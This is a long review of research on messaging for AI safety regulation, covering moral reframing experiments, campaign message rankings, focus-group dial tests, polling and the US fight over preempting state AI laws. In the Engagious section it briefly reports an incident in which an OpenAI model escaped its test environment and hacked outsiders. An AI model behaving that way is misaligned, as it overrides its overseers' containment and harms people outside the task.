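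One of these experiments used a nationally representative sample and a hypothesis registered in advance, so the result is fairly strong. But the participants were judging a candidate, and conservatives who read the patriotic version thought his values were closer to their own. They may have warmed to him without thinking any better of redistribution. If that is how reframing works, a campaign for AI rules would gain more from finding speakers whom conservatives already consider their own than from rewriting its leaflets.

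### Conservative values and medical AI

Castelo and Ward (2021) ran an early direct test of moral reframing on AI in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*. In their surveys, conservatives were less willing than liberals to trust AI to drive a car or diagnose a disease, apparently because they saw more risk in it. The two groups did not differ in this way on tasks where mistakes matter little, such as recommending music.

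Castelo and Ward tried to reduce this aversion by having 400 Americans each read one of two 200-word arguments for using AI in healthcare. The fairness argument was that AI would make access to good care more equal, and the purity argument was that it would mean fewer diseased and infected people. A similar purity argument had raised conservative support for universal health insurance in earlier research.

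| Average support for AI in healthcare | After fairness argument | After purity argument |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 7.90 | 7.07 |
| Conservatives | 6.51 | 6.76 |
| Difference | 1.39 | 0.31 |

The small difference among conservatives could easily be due to chance. Liberals who read the purity argument were clearly less supportive than those who read the fairness argument. Castelo and Ward say the purity argument reduced liberal support, but no group read a neutral text, so the fairness argument may have raised it instead.

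The gap between liberals and conservatives was much smaller after the purity argument, mainly because liberals were less enthusiastic. That argument also left fewer people convinced, so an advocate who judged messages only by how well they united the two sides would have picked the less persuasive one.

In a second attempt, Castelo and Ward recruited 200 conservatives and combined three values in one text. It argued that AI would reduce disease, that technological innovation is the American way, and that keeping Americans healthy is a patriotic duty. Average support was 6.23 among those who read this text, compared with 6.26 among those who read an argument based on fairness and care.

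These results rule out a large effect but not a smaller one that could still be useful. The first experiment included only 54 conservatives. In the second, after exclusions, comparing two groups of about 94 people could reliably detect only differences of about 0.41 standard deviations or more. Other researchers planning an experiment on moral reframing expected an effect of 0.18, based on earlier work, and calculated that they would need 500 people in each group.

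Castelo and Ward suggest that the arguments might have worked better coming from trusted conservatives than from university researchers in an online survey. They also note that conservatives may have disliked the technology less than the companies developing it, which conservatives saw as liberal. That would fit the 2026 polls in which Republicans had warmed to several of those companies.

Both experiments promoted the use of AI, not its regulation. A conservative who distrusts medical AI might welcome a law requiring companies to test it, so the aversion that Castelo and Ward tried to overcome could help someone arguing for safety rules. The experiments also came before ChatGPT, when "AI in healthcare" was abstract to most people. They are a reason to doubt that conservative moral language works automatically, but they are weak evidence about how it would work for a testing law today.

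A larger experiment on technology also failed to find a reframing effect. In the first of three experiments in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022), Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues gave 2,151 Americans arguments against police surveillance technology. They predicted that people whose views rested on concern about harm would respond most to an argument about harm, and people concerned about liberty to an argument about liberty. Both arguments persuaded people, but matching them to the reader's values made no detectable difference. This is a better test than Castelo and Ward's because the sample was much larger and the arguments were for restraint. However, the researchers matched arguments to individuals' concerns rather than their party, and neither argument appealed to loyalty, authority or purity.

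### Fairness, rights and justice

More people took part in experiments on values that liberals already stress. *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, published by the FrameWorks Institute in May 2026, describes online experiments with 7,867 American adults. The institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on communication, ran them in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023.

In the second wave, some participants read that AI should be fair, some that it should respect people's rights, and some that it should advance justice. Others read calls for regulation as a responsibility of society or of the government. Control groups read no message. The fairness, rights and justice messages were much alike despite their different values. All three said that companies were putting profit before the public interest, that the harm fell mainly on "Black, Brown, and low-income communities,"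 and that people should demand corporate accountability.

All the messages in the three waves were about understanding AI and its biases. None concerned extinction, loss of control or dangerous capabilities, and none appealed to loyalty, authority or purity. The experiments therefore can't show whether appeals to justice win over conservatives better than appeals to patriotism, or whether either would help pass a law on testing advanced models.

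In its main brief, the FrameWorks Institute recommends appealing to justice. It reports that this helped participants in the experiments see how biased AI harms communities of color and people on low incomes. Another recommended message described AI as an echo of society's biases. When this message also mentioned the power of those who control AI, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 percent higher than in the control group, compared with 1.75 percent higher without the mention of power.

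The researchers also asked about support for policies, including a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm and mandatory independent audits of training data. But the charts in the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement show changes only in understanding. Learning that AI can be biased is a plausible step toward supporting audits, but in the experiments on job loss, people often changed their beliefs about AI without changing their views on policy. The charts also don't separate Republicans from Democrats. With about 225 people per message, the researchers could have detected only a large difference between the parties.

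The FrameWorks Institute's recommendations could also cause trouble within a coalition. The institute advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data and to add that it isn't conscious. According to the brief, this reassured interview and focus group participants who had feared that AI might take over, and they began to talk about AI as something people can control. The institute counts this as a success because it lets people focus on present harms. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its toolkit for campaigners, also warns against metaphors implying that AI "thinks" or "decides" on its own.

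Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk didn't make people noticeably less concerned about present harms. But the institute's interviews suggest that explaining bias in this way could weaken concern about loss of control. The evidence for this is thin because it comes mostly from small groups and a pilot survey of 250 people, all of whom read some version of the definition. Still, an organization that campaigns on extinction would have good reason to object to including the definition in a joint leaflet. The definition also fits a program that scores loan applications better than it fits AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

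The brief also argues that Americans tend to blame misuse of AI on individual "bad actors" and so underestimate the need to regulate the industry. That may have been true when the institute did its research, but most voters in Toscano and Stone's 2026 survey would penalize a company whose AI helped a terrorist. Many people now seem able to blame both the user and the company.

### The cost of moral language

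An argument that persuades people by appealing to right and wrong can also moralize their new opinion, turning it from a preference into a moral conviction that resists evidence about consequences. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured both persuasion and moralization, using messages that opposed police surveillance technology or hiring algorithms.

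The moral messages said the technology was harmful, violated people's liberty or treated them unfairly. The nonmoral message said it was expensive and inefficient. Control groups read a neutral description. Participants then rated their support for the technology and how closely their view was connected to their beliefs about right and wrong. The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations.

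| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | -0.44 | +0.24 |
| Police surveillance | Liberty | -0.42 | +0.16 |
| Police surveillance | Cost and inefficiency | -0.43 | -0.10, not significant |
| Hiring algorithms (1,590 people) | Harm and fairness | -0.44 | +0.22 |
| Hiring algorithms | Cost and inefficiency | -0.46 | -0.15 |
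| Hiring algorithms, repeated (1,015 people) | Harm and fairness | -0.78 | +0.55 |
| Hiring algorithms, repeated | Cost and inefficiency | -0.67 | -0.20 |

The moral and nonmoral messages were about equally persuasive but had opposite effects on moral conviction. This pattern appeared in all three experiments and for two technologies, so it is fairly reliable.

The third experiment also tested willingness to compromise. Participants played a bargaining game for money after the researchers told them that their partner held the opposite view of hiring algorithms. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none. They reached a deal only if both chose the same policy, and policies closer to the partner's position gave the partner more of the money. People who had read the moral message offered their partner 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group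 did. They were also more likely to support a political candidate who refused to compromise.

This effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for moralization. If the message had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the game would still occur about 4 times in 100. Readers of the nonmoral message didn't differ significantly from the control group in the game, but that doesn't show that they were more willing to compromise than readers of the moral message. The moral message also didn't significantly reduce support for a candidate willing to negotiate. Participants made all these choices shortly after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long any reluctance to compromise lasts.

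Even a modest loss of flexibility could matter for AI legislation, which usually involves bargaining. Suppose Congress considered a bill that required companies to test advanced models but also preempted stricter state laws. Someone who supports testing because it would prevent expensive accidents might accept that trade. Someone who believes that companies have no right to gamble with people's lives might see it as a betrayal. Such firmness helps a campaign that wants to block preemption. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also cite research linking moral conviction to more political engagement and collective action.

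Moral messages may have different drawbacks depending on the emotions they provoke. In the experiments on hiring algorithms, the moral message made people angrier and more disgusted than the control text did. People who felt more disgust held stronger moral convictions. Anger was linked to stronger convictions in only one of the two experiments, and fear in neither. If AI follows the same pattern, a frightening account of extinction might moralize opinion less than a message accusing executives of greed. However, the links between emotion and conviction are only correlations, and many speeches about AI combine both kinds of message.

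### Opponents who would not be reassured

Some Americans already moralize AI outside experiments. In the working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analyzed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language in those about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified food. A summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* reports that the study covered 69,890 headlines and that moral language rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

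The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal work and romantic companionship. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 percent opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said their view wouldn't change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. If just over half of the opponents of each use felt this way, people with this fixed opposition would make up about 3 percent of the public for the least opposed use and 22 percent for the most opposed. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents said their view wouldn't change for three of the four uses studied.

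People's attitudes to the different uses were closely related, which suggests a general moral reaction to AI. Yet opponents usually gave practical reasons for their views. The researchers also invited some participants back 75 or 573 days later to do a task in which using AI would have helped them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 percent less.

The survey question has a weakness, because people asked to imagine that AI has proved safe may not believe it could, and may answer "no" to express that doubt. The link with later behavior is harder to dismiss, but people who had moralized AI may also have used it less because they had less experience with it.

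A coalition for safety rules can't count on all these opponents. Testing laws are designed to let some AI systems pass and go on sale. Someone who believes that AI companions are wrong in themselves would gain little from proof that one is safe, and might see the test as a seal of approval. That person would more naturally join a campaign for a ban. The coalition could also lose people with practical worries, because a good safety record might satisfy them and end their interest in new rules.

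Not every fixed moral objection is a failure of reasoning. Many people think defendants should have a human judge even if a machine would make fewer errors, because they believe a person's freedom should depend on someone who can answer for the decision. Evidence about error rates wouldn't refute them, any more than evidence that torture works would refute someone who opposes it on principle. The religious arguments from human dignity have a similar structure.

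Oldemburgo de Mello has taken up this objection herself. The title of her first essay on the research, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), sums up her worry about moralization. In a second essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she accepts that principled opposition to AI could be reasonable but asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people moralize. This is a better question than whether people's views respond to consequences. An objection to machine judges may be easier to defend as reasonable than an objection to all AI, which includes systems that detect cancer and systems that write love letters.

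### Using the other side's language

Even if conservative moral language persuades conservatives, a campaign still needs its liberal supporters to use it. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes five online experiments in which Monica Gamez-Djokic of Purdue University and her colleagues asked people how willing they would be to share messages for causes they mostly already supported.

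The first two experiments, with 378 and 392 participants, tested messages about abortion. Liberals were significantly less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights when it appealed to the sanctity of the family, social order and spiritual purity than when it appealed to autonomy and preventing harm. Conservatives were about equally willing to share a message against abortion rights whichever set of values it appealed to.

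Two larger experiments on immigration gave the same result. Among 1,468 participants, liberals were much more willing to support a message against separating immigrant families when it appealed to compassion and human rights than when it appealed to authority and national integrity. Some evidence suggested that their reluctance was slightly stronger when sharing the message publicly than when endorsing it anonymously. Among the 922 people who read a message for stronger border control, the moral language made little difference to conservatives.

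A fifth experiment, with 389 people, investigated the reason using messages about companies that had damaged the environment or dismissed complaints of sexual harassment. Liberals still agreed with the cause, but they thought that sharing a message in conservative moral language would spread conservative values. Those who thought so most strongly were the least willing to share it.

The main weakness of these experiments is that participants mostly said what they would share, but didn't actually share anything. Most of the issues also divide the parties deeply, so an appeal to purity in an argument about abortion immediately suggests which side the speaker is on. Neither party is closely associated with the issue of testing AI models yet, so an appeal to loyalty in an argument about it might not suggest a side, and liberals might be less reluctant to share it. However, Dolan describes no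 experiment on AI.

If the pattern holds for AI, a joint campaign would face a tradeoff. A common statement that appeals to patriotism and tradition might win over some conservative readers, but liberals might do less to spread it. A statement that appeals to fairness and preventing harm would suit liberals and might lose little help from conservatives who already support the rules, because they seem willing to share a cause they like in either language. It would probably be less persuasive to conservatives who don't support the rules.

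The partners could instead write separate messages and let each group speak to its own members. A Baptist pastor and a civil rights lawyer don't need to give the same reasons for supporting the same bill. But separate messages are hard to keep separate on social media. A liberal who sees an ally describe AI as a threat to the traditional family may wonder what else the ally wants from the law.

Practical language may be the safest choice for a statement that everyone has to sign. In experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, arguments about cost and inefficiency persuaded people about as well as moral ones and left them with weaker moral convictions. A coalition could likewise argue that finding a fault before release is cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. Gamez-Djokic and her colleagues compared only two kinds of moral language, so their experiments don't show whether people would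 be eager to share a practical message.

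## What campaigners' message tests find

Campaigns choosing between practical, moral and frightening arguments usually test their own messages, often within a few days, rather than wait for an academic experiment. In the tests that groups have published on AI, messages about jobs and children mostly do well and messages about extinction do badly. Some advocates have concluded that they should talk about extinction less, though the tests support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to.

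### The Seismic ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

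| Theme | Overall result | Groups where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with little difference among its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
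| Extinction | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

The researchers used this method, called maximum difference scaling, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give most of them high marks, while picking the best and worst forces them to choose. Their larger aim was to make voters care more about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and other elites decide policy on subjects few voters care about, so safety rules need public pressure. They hope that anger about everyday harms will produce testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit that it might produce only parental controls for chatbots.

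These researchers are advocates, but their result runs against their own experience. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and that most people seem to be different. Still, they say the test validates an argument they also make on psychological grounds, which is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

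### How a message can rank last and still work

Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, for a total of 63,780 showings, or about 3,543 per message. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If everyone picked at random, each message would get about 886 picks of each kind and score zero.

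Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 scores must average about zero. Some messages will therefore score above zero and others below it, whether all 18 are excellent or all 18 are useless. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could mislead a campaign.

| Hypothetical message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score | Effect on support for a testing law, compared with no message |
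|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,150 | 650 | +0.14 | 0 points |
| Extinction | 600 | 1,250 | -0.18 | +3 points |

A ranking can't fill in the table's last column, because it compares messages only with each other, not with hearing no message. The pattern in the table is plausible. A message about jobs names a worry most people already have, which may be why it sounds compelling, but when Menon and Zhang tested forecasts of job loss, they found no detectable effect on policy views. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues heard that people rarely see the risk to their own job as a political issue, because many think it is up to them to retrain. The headlines about existential risk that Hoes and Gilardi tested did raise fear of catastrophe.

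The method compares messages precisely. With 3,543 showings, chance would move a message's score by only about 0.02 either way, or somewhat more because one person's picks tend to resemble each other. A campaign can therefore rank messages among fairly small groups of people, where an experiment of the same size could detect only very large effects.

Comparing scores between groups is riskier because the scores have to average zero within each group too. If Trump voters scored the inequality theme 0.20 lower than Harris voters did, the other five themes would have to score 0.04 higher among Trump voters on average, even if Trump voters cared no more about any of them. Messages about weapons did better with Trump voters than with most other groups. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to a worldview focused on security, but the way the scores are averaged could also contribute.

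Some separate evidence supports the security explanation. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries. That was the widest of the 15 party gaps the institute charted and probably too wide to be chance alone. Weapons may be a more useful theme for advocates of safety rules than its middling rank suggests, because a law requiring companies to test whether a model can help build a weapon directly addresses the worry about weapons.

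The wording of individual messages also matters when a theme has only three. One message lowered the mental health theme's average: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the average was zero. Weak wording could also have lowered the extinction theme's average. That theme did poorly in nearly every demographic group, but that doesn't rule this out, since every group saw the same three messages.

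### A British trial with a different list

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, tried to measure action as well as preference. Its director's appeal for funds, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who join campaigns. The lab planned to randomly assign people to read about different harms, then see whether they would sign a petition or join a group. The director acknowledged that the project could fail because messages might work in a survey but not outside it.

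The trial involved 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports the results as an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

Extinction also came last in the British trial, which used a stronger method. Jobs did less well than in the American ranking. That may be a national difference, but each ranking compares only the messages that were tested, and the lists differed. The Seismic test had no environmental theme, and the British trial, according to the post, didn't cover children and AI companions.

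The meaning of extinction's score of 14 depends on what zero represents. If zero represents people who read about no harm, reading about extinction made people more willing to act, but only about a seventh as much as reading about environmental harm did. Otherwise, reading about extinction may have had no effect.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence of mobilization than a stated preference, but the figure combines all groups, so it doesn't show that people who read about extinction signed less often. If the trial kept the eight groups in the original plan, each had about 430 people, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more between two groups' signing rates.

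Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though this is only a correlation. Provoking anger might also hurt a campaign later, because the moral messages that made people angry in the experiments on hiring algorithms also made them slightly less willing to compromise. The founder who wrote the post warns against provoking outrage.

The founder also compares a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes only a minute, and neighbors who oppose a building know exactly what they want and whom to ask.

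### Messages about children

Children may be the safest theme for a coalition that wants members from both parties. All three Seismic messages about children did well, so their success didn't depend on one particular wording. People without children ranked the theme second. In the focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

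The Seismic Foundation surveyed people in five countries in June 2025. Among parents, 69 percent worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52 percent worried about a friendship with one. Among all respondents, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60 percent) than on jobs (57 percent).

Trippenbach and colleagues also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through years of public warnings about extinction and then rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old in California. They concede that search data are volatile, and people who look up regulation after a tragedy may not support any particular law.

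The better evidence on children comes from the Institute for Family Studies experiment, in which supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. The theme of protecting children fits that policy, but it fits testing for dangerous capabilities less well. A parent who wants chatbots to stop flirting with teenagers could be satisfied by an age limit, which would still let developers release the most powerful models untested.

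### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups, tested whole scripts in July and August 2026, rather than the single sentences that a ranking tests. It held separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The researchers expected that people would listen to warnings about catastrophe only after hearing about familiar problems, so the script began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to future dangers and ended with six policies.

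Three of the six are safety rules in the strict sense: government testing of AI systems, reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. The other three are tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress doesn't, and more say for citizens over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Focus groups are a poor way to show that two opinions are unrelated, but larger polls suggest the same thing. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 71 percent of likely voters supported mandatory safety testing before release. In The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters a few days earlier, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If both polls describe the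 electorate accurately, at least 44 percent of voters support testing without thinking extinction is likely.

The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outsiders. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw talk of catastrophic risk as fearmongering.

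A real example is plausibly more convincing than a prediction, much as stories with an identifiable victim raise more concern than statistics. But Engagious also made other changes between the rounds. In the second script, it admitted that the danger sounded like a Hollywood movie, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. There was also new AI news by then. Without a control group or published group sizes, there is no way to know how much of the improvement came from the incident.

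Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly," according to Engagious, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Campaigners might address both complaints by naming a specific rule and who will check compliance in their scripts.

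Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* reaches a similar conclusion from dial tests of five policy messages in Britain. The most persuasive messages said who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen next. Since these messages did all four, the tests can't show which part people responded to.

Engagious names no sponsor for its work, but the researchers were clearly looking for a script that would win support for guardrails, and they report finding a "compelling narrative." The dials recorded how people reacted to it in a room with others who shared their politics, but not whether anyone later wrote to Congress or what participants thought a week later.

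### Choosing a messenger

The executives may have failed with conservatives for several reasons. Conservatives may distrust technology companies, or they may think that someone who keeps building something can't really believe it will kill everyone. They may also have found the prediction implausible regardless of who made it. Engagious never had anyone else deliver the same warning, so it's unclear from the groups whether the problem was the messenger or the argument.

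Musk's warning was effective in the arms-race experiment of the late 2010s, but he has since become a partisan figure. The 2026 groups heard his name alongside Altman's and Amodei's, so their responses are weak evidence about Musk alone. Brodeur and colleagues found a scientist and a journalist about equally persuasive, but both are outsiders with no obvious stake in AI. A pastor or a laid-off worker might be more or less persuasive than either.

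Some groups that warn about extinction are looking for messengers whom audiences already follow. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, where creators who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips got advice on explaining that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. The approach has a basis in research going back to the 1940s, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, which found that people's votes depended heavily on personal contact with opinion leaders in their own communities. But audiences who trust a creator on romance novels may not trust the same creator on superintelligence. This would be easy to test by having a creator and a stranger read the same script.

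### Tests by industry and by groups that warn of extinction

Industry-funded groups have published much less of this kind of research, perhaps because a campaign gains nothing by showing its opponents which messages work. The nearest counterpart is *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a study by the communications consultancy Teneo of how to win the argument over AI in Britain. Teneo collected data from the public, 102 members of Parliament and 502 technology professionals in early 2026. In one chapter title, it calls the public "divided" and "misread by the tech industry."

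Engagious also tested a script for the other side. It promised rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy, and described AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants mostly didn't believe it. This is weak evidence that grand versions of salvation framing are hard to make persuasive, and it fits the poor reception of Andreessen's statement in the Institute for Family Studies survey. But researchers who wanted guardrails to win ran the test, and a company's own writers would probably have produced a more modest and believable script.

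Groups that favor talking about superintelligence report more encouraging results, but their methods are weaker. Noah Wilson describes a pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The wording suggests that people were describing how much their views had changed, which people are not good at judging.

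A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans to assess reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Majorities called the benefits good reasons to build it and the risks good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were especially likely to see the risks as a good reason to hold back. Respondents could approve of both kinds of reason, a problem that a forced ranking avoids.

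The AI Policy Institute got even higher numbers by asking likely voters whether they agreed with statements, without presenting opposing arguments. Eighty-four percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, including 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, with the parties one point apart.

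The institute asked about federal oversight in eight other ways, five of them with a competing option, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. For example, 68 percent of voters preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, while 20 percent preferred a light touch. The institute treats this range as evidence that support survives changes in framing, but the eight questions also covered different policies, so they don't isolate the effect of wording.

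Eighty-four percent of voters can call loss of control serious while extinction finishes last in a ranking, because agreeing with a warning doesn't require them to put it above other concerns. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. An earlier study, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, also found that some people weighed AI risk against other problems. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. The most common objection, which 36 percent of those who disagreed mentioned, was that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more.

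Extinction messages may therefore suit people whose job is to think about unlikely disasters better than the general public. The founder who wants campaigners to lead with everyday harms makes an exception for the group ControlAI, whose team of three used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The politicians weren't randomly assigned to hear about extinction or jobs, so persistent personal lobbying may have mattered more than the message. Still, a hundred legislators can do more for a bill than a large number of people who find a message about jobs compelling.

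## Alliances for AI rules in practice

Getting a hundred politicians to endorse AI safety measures, as ControlAI did in Britain, is easier than keeping them united while they negotiate a law. In the United States, people who agree on little else have taken the same side on several AI laws since 2025, mostly to stop the federal government from preempting state rules. So far they have had much more success blocking laws than writing them.

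### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Opposition grew mainly after the vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the bill and said afterwards she hadn't known the provision was in it. The opponents soon included left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and populist Republicans, according to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, and they gave quite different reasons.

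| Opponents | Main argument | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing Democrats, such as Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders | Technology companies would escape responsibility for harm | Sovereignty (public against companies) |
| Unions | States could no longer protect workers from AI in hiring, management and driving | Labor |
| Religious conservatives | Nothing should supersede people made in God's image, and children need protection | Salvation, as a false promise |
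| Populists, such as Greene and Steve Bannon | The provision violated states' rights and freed "tech bros" from rules for a decade | Sovereignty (both versions) |
| Republican governors and state legislators | States would lose laws they had just passed to protect their citizens | Sovereignty (states against Washington) |

Someone who likes AI could make several of these arguments. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but not a provision that took away states' powers. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted her state to regulate lightly, but objected that the moratorium would undo a new Texas law protecting children. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May of that year wanted AI to accelerate responsibly, not to slow down. None of the politicians Woolf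 quotes on the moratorium mentioned extinction.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and a budget bill needs only a simple majority there. If the whole Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could remove it. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson opposed it, which gave Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee considerable bargaining power. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, negotiated a compromise with her that cut it to five years and exempted some laws, including some on child safety. Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and others then contacted her office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1.

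### How much framing explains

Senators agreed less about the moratorium than their 99 to 1 vote to remove it suggests. By the time they voted, everyone knew its supporters would lose, and Cruz himself voted with the majority. A few Republicans had already decided the outcome, so most of the others had nothing to gain by defending an unpopular provision.

The rules for budget bills also helped the opponents. Provisions in these bills must affect federal spending or revenue, so the Senate's version tied the moratorium to broadband grants, which gave states a financial reason to object as well. Senators can also propose amendments one after another before the final vote, so opponents could force a separate vote on the moratorium without defeating a bill that most Republicans wanted.

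Many opponents of the moratorium were protecting their own powers, whatever language they used. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it because it would have stopped them from enforcing their states' AI laws. Blackburn's state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. But this doesn't explain everyone's position either. Cruz backed the moratorium even though it would have undone a new law in Texas, the state he represents, and Bannon opposed it with no state law to defend.

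Framing may have mattered most by giving Republicans a respectable reason to oppose something the White House wanted. A senator could say she was defending children or her state rather than siding with Democrats. Senators may also have decided for other reasons and then chosen the most convenient argument, which can't be ruled out from their votes and speeches. Greene's reversal looks more like a response to information, since she changed her position when she learned what the bill contained. Blackburn's followed pressure from people with influence over Republican voters, which is closer to a party cue.

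### Later attempts at preemption

Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Their leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill but gave up in December. That bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked preemption without Republican help. This second defeat is therefore weaker evidence of a cross-party alliance than the first.

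Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11 told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

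States may still weaken their AI laws before any court orders them to, as Colorado did after the alliance against preemption had helped preserve the state's right to regulate AI. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before a court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice, which Democratic governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

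In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the draft Great American AI Act, which offered audits of leading AI developers every six months in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had reached no consensus, and Trump remained opposed.

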